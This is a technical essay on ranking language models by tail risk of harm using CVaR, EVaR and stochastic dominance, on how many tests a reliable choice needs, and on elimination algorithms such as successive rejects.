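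It's easier to multiply CVaR by q first. The product is the part of the mean that comes from the worst fraction q of tests. For Model A, the tail contributes 0.1 and the other tests 0.4. For Model B, the tail contributes the whole 0.2. The evaluator can then choose how much weight to give harm in the tail relative to harm outside it. Model A is safer if that weight is more than four, and Model B if it is less. This combines the two arguments above, but the evaluator has to choose a weight as well as q.

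**Entropic value-at-risk**, or EVaR, is a stricter measure than CVaR. Ahmadipour and Garivier define it as

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_q(X) = \inf_{z > 0} \frac{1}{z}\left[\ln E\!\left(e^{zX}\right) + \ln\frac{1}{q}\right]$$

where "inf" means the lowest value that the expression reaches or approaches. Like CVaR, EVaR is the highest mean that someone could produce by changing the frequencies. Instead of limiting how much more common each outcome can become, it limits the total change, which it measures by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Rare outcomes can therefore become more than 1/q times as common. For Model B at q = 1%, the failure rate can rise from 0.2% to about 82%, roughly 400 times as high.

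EVaR is never lower than CVaR at the same q, so a model that meets a limit on EVaR also meets it on CVaR. This makes EVaR useful for a cautious approval test, but it has drawbacks for ranking models. Its exponential gives great weight to the top of the harm scale, where the numbers are least certain, and few of the people responsible for the decision will be able to say whether an EVaR of 82 is acceptable. Ahmadipour and Garivier also prove that in one-parameter exponential families, EVaR selects the same arm as the mean.

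**Second-order stochastic dominance** compares models without requiring a choice of q. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) propose it for language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. One model dominates another if its CVaR of harm is no higher than the other's at every tail fraction. This includes the mean, which is the CVaR at q = 100%. The dominant model is at least as good for every evaluator who considers each further point of harm at least as bad as the one before.

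If one candidate dominates all the others, it is the safest whatever q we choose, but often no candidate does. None of Models A, B and C dominates another, because the CVaRs of B and C cross at q = 0.55%, those of A and B at 2%, and those of A and C at 3.5%.

Nitsure and colleagues therefore also use a relaxed version that always produces a ranking. For each pair of models, they plot the harm from the worst fraction q of tests against q, with one curve per model. They square the distance between the curves at each q and calculate what share of the total comes from values of q where the supposedly safer model is worse. A share of 0 means that the supposedly safer model fully dominates the other. They then rank each model by its average share against all the others.

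For rare harm, this version comes very close to ranking by the mean. Once q exceeds a model's failure rate, its curve is flat at its mean harm. Models A and B are both flat from 5% to 100%, so that range almost entirely determines how they compare. Model B is worse than A at every tail fraction below 2%, but those fractions make up only about 0.25% of the total. The relaxed test ranks the three models in the same order as their means: B, C, A. An evaluator who wants to emphasise severe failures would have to restrict the comparison to small tail fractions, and so would still have to choose a range of q.

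The same paper reports that Flan-T5, an older model, ranked sixth of twelve by mean win rate but close to last by stochastic dominance. Win rate counts how often a model beats the others but ignores by how much, so the gap between these rankings is not a disagreement between mean severity and CVaR.

### Mean and CVaR rankings of real models

Abhishek and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, using CVaR at q = 5%. They conclude that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure, but their main table contains no such pair. Wherever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. The safest and least safe models differ about 14-fold on the mean but only 5-fold on CVaR.

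Ranking the models by mean instead of CVaR swaps only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.99 (1 would mean identical orders). Even that swap may be due to chance, since the two models' uncertainty intervals overlap on both measures. Changing the tail fraction q from 5% to 10% or 2.5% also gives a correlation of 0.99 with the original CVaR ranking, so the choice between mean and CVaR matters about as little here as the choice of q.

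An appendix describes a different pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, as a "decision flip", meaning that CVaR changes their order. But the accompanying table ranks them seventh and eighth on both measures. Their CVaRs differ by 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 1.25, so the data don't establish which has the worse tail.

The mean and CVaR rankings differ slightly more on the separate scores for bias, fairness, ethics and unreliability, with two or three pairs of adjacent models swapping places on each score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still the safest in all eight rankings.

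Rare harm can't explain this agreement, because every model has plenty of harm outside the worst 5%. The share of a model's harm that lies in the tail, calculated as CVaR times q divided by the mean, is about 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Llama 3.1 405B. CVaR could therefore have changed the order, but it almost never did. A likely reason is that these models differ mainly in their general tendency to give harmful answers, and so behave roughly like members of a one-parameter family.

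Other results mostly agree. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, ran four open-weight models on 30,000 prompts each. The mean and the CVaR of the worst 10% ranked the models in the same order when the score was based on how unlikely the text was, although that score doesn't measure harm. With a toxicity score, tail shape added nothing useful to the mean and CVaR. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four models in Chinese. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had the lowest rates of unsafe answers (11.06%) and of unsafe answers that someone could readily act on (4.24%), and Kimi-K2.5 had the highest (28.43% and 18.55%).

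Some evidence suggests that how often a model fails and how severely it fails don't always go together. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes DeepMath-Zero as having a fairly high attack success rate but low toxicity scores in every category, while DAPO-Qwen-32B scored high on both. DeepMath-Zero fits the pattern of Model A, though a toxicity score mostly reflects offensive language and would miss politely worded instructions for making a weapon. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI method that trains models to give a safe partial answer instead of simply refusing. Models trained this way failed less severely when they did fail, but they also failed less often, so they would probably look better by the mean as well.

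The clearest reversal concerns cost rather than harm. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often random-looking prompts cause models to write extremely long outputs. They gave the same distribution of prompts to two models:

| | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which the worst 10% begins | 2,035 tokens | 330 tokens |
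| Length at which the worst 1% begins | 3,652 tokens | 562 tokens |
| Chance of at least 20,000 tokens | 0.13% | 0.39% |

Nemotron is much worse than Qwen by VaR at 10% or 1%, but Qwen is three times as likely to produce an extremely long output. Each figure comes from a single run of a method that estimates rare events indirectly, so the factor of three is uncertain. Still, Qwen is a plausible example of a real model that usually behaves better but occasionally behaves much worse, and an evaluator who stopped at the worst 1% would have missed this.

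Sometimes the tests can't distinguish between the models on any measure. Three of the four models that Owiredu-Ashley attacked never took a harmful action, so their mean, VaR and CVaR are all 0.

The choice of benchmark and scoring method may matter more than the choice of risk measure. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by unsafe rate under different combinations of the two. The models at the extremes kept fairly stable positions, but for seven models nearer the middle, the standard deviation of the rank was between 1.3 and 2.6 places. That is much more movement than the one swap among Abhishek and colleagues' eleven models. An evaluator with limited time should probably spend it on choosing attacks and judges before deciding between the mean and CVaR.

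### Setting the tail fraction

CVaR can be interpreted as a worst-case mean, which suggests a way to choose q. The evaluator estimates how many times more common failures could become in real use than in testing, and sets q to one divided by that number. For example, if determined attackers might make failures 20 times as common, q is 5%. Nobody can estimate this number precisely, but people who know the intended users can discuss it more usefully than they can a percentile.

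A small pilot can then show whether the choice of q matters. If every candidate fails in clearly less than a fraction q of pilot tests, the evaluator can rank by mean harm and report having done so. If some fail more often, the evaluator should keep CVaR and plan for enough tests, since a smaller q leaves fewer results for estimating it. Even q = 1% is far less strict than aviation standards. It is meant for comparing candidates, and a low CVaR at that level doesn't show that a model is free of catastrophic failures.

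The evaluator should fix q before the main tests, for the same reason as the harm scale. Zhou compared the models' tail shapes at five tail fractions from 5% to 1%, and two models appeared to differ at 3% but not at the other four. Someone who had tried all five comparisons and reported only the one at 3% would have published a false result. Small samples caused a similar problem. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to change its tail shape substantially, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was about a thirtieth as large.

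After the tests, it's still worth plotting each candidate's CVaR against q. If one candidate is lowest throughout the range that anyone considers reasonable, the exact value of q doesn't matter. If two curves cross, the people responsible only need to decide which side of the crossing point q should be on. For Models A and B, they should pick A if they think failures could become more than 50 times as common in use as in testing.

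## How many tests a reliable choice needs

When the tail fraction q is small, most tests contribute little to an estimate of CVaR, because only about nq of a candidate's n tests fall in the worst fraction q. At q = 1%, 1,000 tests of one candidate give about ten tail results, and 2,000 tests divided equally among five candidates give about four for each.

Chance has a large effect on small failure counts. A model with a true failure rate of 1% will usually fail between 4 and 16 times in 1,000 tests. Two evaluators could run the same tests on the same model and get failure rates that differ by a factor of four.

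### What a run without failures establishes

A candidate with a true failure rate of p passes all n of its tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% when p is above about 3/n. So if a candidate passes every test, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to 0.2%, the failure rate of Model B, takes 1,500.

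A clean run limits CVaR even less. If a candidate fails in a fraction p of tests, and p is no larger than q, its CVaR can be as high as 100p/q on a severity scale from 0 to 100. After 300 clean tests, p could still be 1%, so at q = 1% the CVaR could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The evaluator needs 3,000 clean tests to show that the CVaR is no higher than Model A's 10.

With too few tests, an evaluator can also choose the wrong model. Model A fails so often that 300 tests almost always give its exact CVaR of 10. Model B has a true CVaR of 20 but shows no failures in 55% of 300-test runs, and in those runs an evaluator who ranks by estimated CVaR picks it. With 1,000 tests of each model, the evaluator still picks Model B about 27% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. Reducing that error rate to 5% takes about 5,000 tests of each model.

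CVaR estimates from the minimum formula are also too low on average. The formula's total would be right on average for any threshold fixed in advance, but the formula uses whichever threshold gives the lowest total on the data at hand, which can only lower the estimate. For example, if a model has a 1% chance of scoring 100 on each test and its CVaR at q = 1% is 100, the average estimate is 63 after 100 tests, 88 after 1,000 and 96 after 10,000. A candidate with fewer tests than its rivals can therefore look safer than it is.

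### Telling two candidates apart

Two candidates whose tests all score either 0 or 1, on a severity scale from 0 to 1, give a general estimate of how many tests are needed. One fails in a fraction q of tests and the other in a slightly smaller fraction, q(1 − Δ). The CVaR of each is its failure rate divided by q, so the CVaRs are 1 and 1 − Δ, and the gap is Δ. At q = 1% and Δ = 0.1, the evaluator has to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.9%.

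The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how much one test helps with this. For two distributions P and Q, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The logarithm is positive for results more likely under P and negative for results more likely under Q, so it measures how strongly a result favors P over Q. The KL divergence is its average value per test when P is the true distribution.

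Let P be the candidate that fails in 0.9% of tests and Q the one that fails in 1%. A harmless result is slightly more likely under P and adds about 0.00101 to the evidence. A failure is less likely under P and subtracts about 0.105. If the true rate is 0.9%, these nearly cancel, and the average is only 0.000052 per test. The same happens for any small q and Δ. The harmless results add about qΔ, the failures subtract about qΔ − qΔ²/2, and what remains is

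$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) \approx \frac{q\Delta^2}{2}$$

The number of tests needed is the evidence required divided by the evidence each test provides, so it grows as 1/(qΔ²). Halving the gap Δ quadruples the number of tests, and studying a tail with q ten times smaller multiplies it by ten.

Agrawal and colleagues give ln(1/(4δ)) as the minimum evidence that a procedure must collect on average to err with probability at most δ. For δ = 5%, this is 1.61. When one model is tested against a known standard and each test provides 0.000052 of evidence on average, the minimum is 1.61/0.000052, or about 30,000 tests. Comparing mean harm instead, with failure rates of 0.5 and 0.4, would require only about 80 tests for the same gap of 0.1. With several unknown candidates, the evidence per test depends on how the evaluator divides the tests among them, which the fixed-confidence methods address.

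Both numbers are lower limits that no real procedure quite reaches. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.9%, the most efficient sequential procedure needs about 50,000 tests on average, and a procedure with a sample size fixed in advance needs about 100,000.

If evaluators know neither model's failure rate, they must test both. The table gives the approximate number of tests per model for a 5% chance of choosing the wrong one, when both get the same number of tests and one has a failure rate of exactly q.

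| Tail fraction q | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,800 | 980 | 310 |
| 1% | 51,000 | 5,100 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 514,000 | 51,000 | 16,000 |

With five candidates instead of two, four models rather than one could be wrongly chosen over the safest one. Keeping the total chance of error at 5% then requires nearly twice as many tests per candidate.

Whether an evaluator can afford this many tests depends on what counts as one test. An automated attacker can run 50,000 single queries against each model, but nobody will pay experts for 50,000 red-team sessions. With 400 tests per candidate, the evaluator can reliably distinguish a 1% failure rate from a lower one only if the lower rate is about eight times smaller. Dropping weak candidates early reduces the number of tests needed, as does making failures more common in testing and correcting for this afterwards.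 Raising q from 1% to 5% cuts the number by a factor of about five, but it also measures a broader tail, which changes the ranking here because Model A has the lower CVaR at 1% and Model B at 5%.

### Why no algorithm avoids the factor 1/q

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove a *minimax* lower bound, meaning a limit on how well any algorithm can do on the problem that is hardest for it. Their measure is *regret*. Each test adds the gap between the CVaR of the arm tested and that of the best arm, and the regret is the sum over all tests. For K arms with yes-or-no results, q below one half and a large enough number of tests N, every algorithm faces some problem on which its expected regret is at least

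$$\frac{1}{24e}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)\,N}{q}}$$

When arms are compared by their means, the corresponding bound grows as √(KN), so CVaR adds a factor of 1/√q. Dividing the CVaR bound by N gives an average gap per test of about √(K/(qN)), ignoring constants. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for N gives K/(qΔ²), which agrees with the calculation for two candidates.

The theorem covers regret, and extending it to the number of tests needed for a final choice is an inference. Regret penalises every test of a bad arm, while a red-teamer can test bad models without penalty. But the proof uses the same pair of candidates as above, one that fails in a fraction q of tests and one that fails slightly less often. Their results look so similar that any algorithm has trouble telling them apart, even when only the final choice counts.

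Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so its dependence on q need not be worse than 1/q. The algorithm works for any scores between 0 and 1, including scores that cluster on a few values, as red-team scores do.

Many choices need fewer tests than the worst case. Models A and B differ by 10 points out of 100 (a gap of 0.1), and 5,000 tests of each were enough to choose between them, about a tenth of the 51,000 in the table. Model A's estimate hardly varies, and Model B fails a fifth as often as the candidates in the table, so its estimate varies less than theirs. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. It bounds how far the true CVaR can exceed the estimate, and the bound shrinks as the CVaR falls. For severities between 0 and 1, the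 number of tests then grows roughly as CVaR/(qΔ²). This helps an evaluator who mainly needs to confirm that a safe candidate is safe.

Some other lower bounds with "CVaR" in their name concern a different quantity. *Instantiating Bayesian CVaR lower bounds in Interactive Decision Making Problems* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) bounds the CVaR of the learner's own loss, which depends on how unlucky the learner is with the problem and the data. In the paper's two-armed example, the bound grows as √N, with a constant that stays between about 0.07 and 0.19 at every risk level. This small range doesn't show that a model's tail can be estimated with few tests, because the example still evaluates each arm by its mean.

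### Why older bounds ask for more tests

A *concentration bound* limits the probability that an estimate is wrong by more than a given amount. For severities between 0 and 1, Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, use the bound

$$P\left(|\text{estimate} - \mathrm{CVaR}_q| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 6\exp\left(-\frac{n\,q\,\varepsilon^2}{11}\right)$$

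Solving for n gives 11 ln(6/δ)/(qε²), which scales correctly with q and the error, but the constants are very conservative. For an error below 0.1 with 95% probability at q = 1%, the bound requires about 530,000 tests, while about 34,000 are enough for a candidate with yes-or-no outcomes that fails 0.9% of tests. Such bounds show how the number of tests needed changes with q, but an evaluator planning a budget will do better to simulate a few plausible candidates.

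Many published bounds have q² where this one has q. At q = 1%, the difference multiplies the number of tests by 100. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* is an example. In its 2019 version, Prashanth and colleagues consider *light-tailed* severities, for which the chance of a score above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. For small errors, their bound on the probability of an error above ε is

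$$6\exp\left(-\frac{c\,n\,q^2\varepsilon^2}{2(\sigma^2+\mathrm{VaR}^2)}\right)$$

where σ describes the spread of the scores and c is a constant that depends on the distribution. The version published in 2020 adds a separate bound for *sub-Gaussian* severities, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. As Tan and colleagues restate it, that bound also contains q².

The extra factor comes from how the proofs treat the variance. The CVaR formula divides the average excess over the threshold by q, which multiplies any error in that average by 1/q. To estimate CVaR to within Δ, the evaluator needs to estimate the average excess to within qΔ, which takes about variance/(qΔ)² tests. If the variance is treated as a fixed number, such as the spread of all the scores, the number of tests grows as 1/(q²Δ²).

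But at most a fraction q of tests score above the VaR, and the excess is zero for the rest. Because severities lie between 0 and 1, the excess has variance at most q. This cancels one factor of q and leaves 1/(qΔ²). Wang and colleagues use this fact to make their algorithm match the lower bound.

*Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) has the worse dependence even for losses between 0 and 1, where the variance argument would improve it. Mhammedi and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Wang and Gao with the correct dependence for bounded scores. For unbounded light-tailed scores, Mhammedi and colleagues' own bounds still contain q², but they conjecture that q is enough. This seems plausible because light tails keep even the worst 1% of scores fairly close to the rest.

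Tan and colleagues also give a bound that covers many risk measures at once. It limits the error in the whole estimated distribution and multiplies that error by 1/q. Because the bound is so general, it requires a very large number of tests. For severities between 0 and 1, with q = 1% and an error of 0.1, it applies only beyond about 66 billion tests. They acknowledge that quantile-based methods can give better constants.

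### No guarantee without a limit on severity

All the calculations so far have relied on knowing the highest possible score. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when no such limit is known, no algorithm can choose reliably with a finite expected number of tests. A small change to Model A shows why.

Suppose an algorithm compares Models A and B by CVaR at q = 1%, errs at most 5% of the time on any pair of models, and stops after an average of 100,000 tests of Model A. It should pick Model A, whose CVaR is 10 against Model B's 20. Now replace Model A with a copy that behaves identically except that one test in ten million scores 2 million. This raises the CVaR by about

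$$\frac{0.0000001 \times 2{,}000{,}000}{0.01} = 20$$

to a total of 30, so Model B is now the right choice.

The chance that the new outcome appears before the algorithm stops is at most 100,000 in ten million, or 1%. In the other runs, the test results are exactly what the original Model A would have produced. The algorithm therefore picks the altered model at least 94% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that it errs at most 5% of the time.

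The same argument works for an average of a million or a billion tests if we make the new outcome rarer and more severe. The altered model can be as close to the original in KL divergence as we like while its CVaR is as high as we like, so the evidence per test can be arbitrarily small.

The evaluator needs to know a particular number for the limit in advance, because knowing only that some limit exists doesn't help. The altered Model A has a limit of 2 million, and the algorithm still fails because it can't rule out a limit that high.

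The problem is milder, but not solved, when the budget is fixed. An algorithm can still make its error probability approach zero as the budget grows, without knowing any limit. But Kagrecha and colleagues prove that if it does so on every problem, including those with very heavy tails, its error probability must fall more slowly than exponentially on some problems. Estimates from the plain data can do much worse. If the chance of a score above x falls as 1/x², the error probability may fall only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tests, so doubling the tests halves it. With an exponential rate, doubling the tests could reduce it from 1% to about 0.01%.

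A harm scale capped at 100 avoids all this by definition. But if 100 stands for one death, 20,000 deaths also score 100, so the scores don't show the difference that the theorem is about.

### A limit on the average instead

If the evaluator can't name a highest possible severity, a weaker assumption is enough. Agrawal and colleagues require a known number B such that

$$E\left(|X|^{r}\right) \le B \quad \text{for some known } r > 1$$

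With r = 2, this limits the average squared severity. That average is 5 for Model A, 20 for Model B and 14 for Model C, so B = 100 would be higher than needed.

An outcome with probability p and severity M adds pM² to the average square, so M can be at most √(B/p). The outcome then adds at most √(pB)/q to the CVaR, which approaches zero as the outcome gets rarer. With B = 100 and q = 1%, an outcome with a chance of one in ten million can add at most about 0.3 to the CVaR, instead of the 20 in the example. Limiting the ordinary average (r = 1) would not be enough, because the outcome could then add as much as B/q however rare it was.

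A reliable choice takes more tests under this weaker assumption. For a gap of Δ, the evaluator has to detect outcomes with a probability of q²Δ²/B, which takes on the order of B/(q²Δ²) tests. A better proof could not remove the factor of q². In the 2019 version of their paper, Prashanth and colleagues give a bound for heavy-tailed severities that depends on q and Δ in the same way at r = 2. For r between 1 and 2, their bound contains q to the power r/(r − 1), and repeating the calculation above for general r gives the same power. At r = 1.5, the number of tests grows as 1/(q³Δ³).

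To show that a CVaR at q = 1% is at most 10, the evaluator needs 3,000 clean tests in a row if severity can't exceed 100. If the only limit is that the average squared severity is at most 100, the evaluator needs 30,000.

The number of tests also depends on how the scores are analysed. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2019) caps every score at a cutoff b before estimating the CVaR, so that no single result can dominate. At r = 2, the number of tests in its guarantee grows as 1/(q³Δ⁴). This is because the error bound has nqΔ²/(48b²) in the exponent, and b must be above 2B/(qΔ) to keep the capping from distorting the CVaR too much. With B = 100, q = 1% and an error of 10 points, the cutoff is 2,000 and the guarantee needs about 900 million tests.

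### Where B can come from

The tests can't provide a reliable B for the same reason they can't rule out a very severe outcome. In the example, the rare outcome raised Model A's average squared severity from 5 to about 400,000, but it would not have appeared in 99% of the runs. Agrawal and colleagues suggest estimating the average from the data and multiplying it by a generous factor, but they concede that this needs further assumptions that are just as hard to check.

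If B is too low, a method that caps scores may cut off the failures that should decide the comparison, and running more tests with the same cap won't correct this. The 2020 paper by Kagrecha and colleagues proves a general version of this problem. If an algorithm uses an assumed B to make its error probability fall exponentially on every heavy-tailed problem that fits B, then on some problem that doesn't fit, its error probability never approaches zero. If B is too high, the evaluator needs more tests. In the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, the number of tests was sensitive to the choice of B.

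Kagrecha and colleagues avoid the choice by letting the cutoff rise as results accumulate. The error probability then approaches zero whatever the true B is, at a rate that can be nearly exponential. But the guarantee holds only after a number of tests that depends on B and the gap, so an evaluator with a fixed budget can't tell whether it applies.

It is better to base B on the setting where people will use the model, which the evaluator can do before testing. An agent that can spend at most 500 dollars per task can't waste more than that in one task, and an assistant that talks to one patient at a time will rarely harm many people in one conversation. This approach works less well for general-purpose models, since nobody can say how much harm someone might do with a working weapon design.

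### VaR needs no limit, but can be unstable

Whether a model's VaR is above some severity y depends only on whether more than a fraction q of its tests score above y. Each test either scores above y or doesn't, so the evaluator only has to estimate a rate. The altered Model A still has a VaR of 10, because a one-in-ten-million outcome hardly changes the share of tests above any threshold. Agrawal and colleagues therefore solve the VaR problem without any assumption about severity.

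The number of tests can still be large when a rate is close to q, the case that Szorenyi and colleagues warn about. Model C's VaR at q = 1% is 30 only because its failure rate, 1.05%, is above 1%. Telling 1.05% from 1% takes at least 130,000 tests by the same calculation. CVaR changes much less at this boundary. If Model C's moderate failures fell from 1% of tests to 0.9%, its VaR would fall from 30 to 0, but its CVaR would fall only from 33.5 to 32.

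## Spending a fixed budget by eliminating the worst candidates

An evaluator with N tests and K candidates can run N/K tests on each candidate and pick the one with the lowest estimated CVaR. This baseline is called *equal allocation*. Its weakness is that a candidate that has already failed badly dozens of times gets as many further tests as each of the two that might be safest. Elimination methods drop such a candidate early and use its remaining tests on the others.

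### Successive rejects, by mean and by CVaR

The best-known elimination method for a fixed budget is *successive rejects*, which Tan and colleagues trace to a 2010 paper by Audibert, Bubeck and Munos. The original version selects by mean. The evaluator divides the budget into K − 1 phases and does the same three things in each:

1. Run an equal number of new tests on every candidate still in the comparison.
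2. Estimate each candidate's risk from all its tests so far, including those from earlier phases.
3. Drop the candidate with the highest estimated risk and never test it again.

One candidate remains after the last phase, and the evaluator picks it. Prashanth and colleagues turned this into CVaR-SR by estimating CVaR in step 2 instead of the mean. They kept the original phase lengths. By the end of phase k, each remaining candidate has had a total of

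$$n_k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{L_K}\cdot\frac{N-K}{K+1-k} \right\rceil, \qquad L_K = \frac12 + \sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1i$$

tests, where the outer brackets mean rounding up. The divisor K + 1 − k is the number of candidates in the comparison during phase k, so the total per candidate rises as others drop out. Dividing by L_K makes the phases add up to the budget, and subtracting K from N leaves room for the rounding.

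With three candidates and 12,000 tests, L_K is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3. The formula gives n₁ = 3,000 and n₂ = 4,499. The evaluator runs 3,000 tests on each candidate, drops the worst, runs 1,499 more on each of the other two, and drops the worse of those. This uses 11,998 tests and leaves two unused.

At q = 1%, the first decision rests on 30 tail results per candidate and the second on about 45, which are small samples for irreversible decisions. Model B fails about six times in 3,000 tests, and each failure adds 3.3 points to its estimated CVaR, so one or two fewer failures by chance would noticeably lower its estimate. With five candidates and 2,000 tests, the schedule drops the first candidate after 224 tests each, when each has about two tail results.

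The choice of estimator matters even more here than in a single final comparison, because an eliminated model cannot return. CVaR-SR as published uses the estimator that puts Model A's CVaR near 50, above those of B and C, so it would drop Model A at the first cut, although A is the safest of the three by CVaR. With the minimum formula, which Tan and colleagues use for their estimator, a typical run drops Model C first and then compares A with B.

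### The error bound and its unknown constants

Prashanth and colleagues prove that CVaR-SR picks the wrong candidate with probability at most

$$4K(K-1)\exp\left(-\frac{(N-K)\,q\,G}{H\,L_K}\right), \qquad H = \max_{i\ge 2}\frac{i}{\min\{\Delta_i/2,\ \Delta_i^2/4\}}$$

Here Δᵢ is the gap of the i-th safest candidate, and G is a constant that depends on the score distributions. The bound shrinks exponentially as N grows, but more slowly for harder problems, which have a larger H.

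The form of H follows from how the best candidate can be eliminated. The evaluator drops it after phase k only if its estimate is the highest of those remaining. Only k − 1 candidates have been dropped by then, so at least one of the k worst is still in the comparison, and the best candidate must look worse than that one. When i candidates remain, the rival closest to the best among these k is the i-th safest candidate. Each remaining candidate has then had roughly N/(i L_K) tests, so a larger i leaves fewer tests for telling the two apart, and a smaller gap between them requires more. H is the worst combination of i and gap over all values of i.

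On a severity scale from 0 to 1, Models B and C have gaps of 0.1 and 0.235 at q = 1%. The squared term is the smaller one for both, and i divided by Δᵢ²/4 is 800 for Model B and about 217 for Model C. H is the larger value, 800. Making Model C more dangerous would not change H, because H depends here on how hard it is to tell A from B.

However, the evaluator can't calculate the bound's value. H depends on the gaps, which are unknown before testing. G is even harder to determine, because it depends partly on how densely the scores lie around each candidate's VaR. Red-team scores that cluster on a few round numbers have no such density, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Without G, the evaluator can't work out the error probability for 12,000 tests, the budget for a 5% error probability, or even whether the bound is below 100%. The single factor of q in the exponent isn't a reliable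 guide either, because the concentration bound behind the proof has q² for small errors, so G presumably contains another q.

An evaluator can still run successive rejects without knowing these constants. Tan and colleagues point out that the constants appear only in the algorithm's analysis, whereas methods based on confidence intervals need them to decide which arm to test next.

If severity has a known maximum, an evaluator can get a guarantee without unknown constants by using the same elimination argument with the bound that Kagrecha and colleagues use for scores between 0 and 1. But for Models A, B and C at q = 1%, guaranteeing a 5% error probability this way requires about 6.4 million tests, although 5,000 tests of each model are enough to tell A from B. Simulation is therefore again the better way to plan a budget.

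### When elimination beats equal allocation

How much elimination helps depends heavily on the number of candidates. The table gives the expected number of tail results per candidate at q = 1% with 12,000 tests in total.

| Candidates | Equal allocation | Successive rejects, first cut | Successive rejects, final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| 5 | 24 | 13 | 34 |
| 10 | 12 | 5 | 25 |
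| 20 | 6 | 2 | 19 |

With three candidates, the last two each get only about 12% more tests than under equal allocation, and the first elimination is based on 25% fewer tests per candidate. With 20 candidates, the last two each get more than three times as many tests as under equal allocation, but the first elimination is based on about two tail results per candidate.

If the evaluator makes a cut after seeing almost no tail results, it tends to remove candidates whose failures are frequent but mild. With only 300 tests for Models A, B and C, the evaluator would make the first cut after testing each model 75 times. About 38% of the time, that cut would eliminate Model A because neither B nor C had failed yet.

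Which method does better also depends on the gaps between the best candidate and the others. Kagrecha and colleagues expect successive rejects to do better when the candidates are well separated, and equal allocation to do well when all the others are about equally far from the best. Their error bounds agree. Suppose nine of ten candidates are worse than the best by the same gap Δ. Leaving out constants, and assuming a harm scale with a maximum, the exponent in the bound is about NΔ²/10 for equal allocation and NΔ²/24 for successive rejects. If only one candidate has the gap Δ and the other eight are far worse, the exponent for successive rejects improves to about NΔ²/5, while the one for equal allocation stays at NΔ²/10.

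When the two safest candidates are very close, no way of dividing the tests helps much. Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) proved a limit for two models that holds even if the evaluator knows both distributions and only has to find out which model has which. For failure rates of 1% and 0.9%, the error probability can't in the long run fall faster than about e^(−0.000054N), where N is the number of tests. At 12,000 tests, that expression equals 0.52. Picking the wrong one of two nearly equal models also does little harm, so an evaluator may want to decide in advance how small a gap counts as a tie.

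The evaluator doesn't have to use the standard phase lengths. Kagrecha and colleagues analyse a general version that can drop several candidates at once. Its special cases include equal allocation, which makes all the cuts at the end, and *sequential halving*, which drops half the remaining candidates each time. When failures are rare, it seems sensible to delay the first cut until the tail contains enough results. With five candidates and 12,000 tests, for example, an evaluator could run 2,000 tests on each, drop three at once, and run 1,000 more on each of the remaining two. The first decision would then rest on 20 tail results per candidate instead of the 13 that the standard phase lengths give, and the final one on 30 instead of 34.

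An evaluator who wants a shortlist rather than a single winner can use Q-SAR, a related 2021 algorithm by Zhang and Ong that Tan and colleagues describe. It selects several arms by VaR. After each phase, it accepts or rejects one arm and stops testing it.

### Algorithms that assume nothing about the tail

Plain CVaR estimates are adequate on a harm scale that stops at 100. For harms with no natural maximum, such as the amount of data an agent deletes, many methods cap each score at a cutoff b. The evaluator has to calculate b from assumptions about how heavy the tails are. Kagrecha and colleagues show what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

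One simulation compared ten arms by CVaR at q = 5%. The best arm had a CVaR of 2.55 and a light tail. The other nine had a CVaR of 3.00, and five of them had heavy tails, with the chance of a loss above x falling only as 1/x² for large x. One version of successive rejects set its cutoff using r = 1.9, B = 0.057 and a smallest gap of 0.45, where r and B describe the limit on the average of |X|^r. Another used r = 2, B = 0.05 and a gap of 0.6, and it performed very poorly despite the seemingly small errors in these values.

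This happens because the two versions use different cutoffs. The experiment's formula, (4B/(qΔ)) to the power 1/(r − 1), gives about 13 for the first version and 6.7 for the second. Capping at 13 lowers the CVaR of the heavy-tailed arms from 3.00 to about 2.79, still well above the best arm's 2.55. Capping at 6.7 lowers it to just under 2.60. This shrinks the gap from 0.24 to about 0.045, and detecting a gap that small takes nearly 30 times as many tests. With a cutoff below about 6, the heavy-tailed arms would look safer than the best arm.

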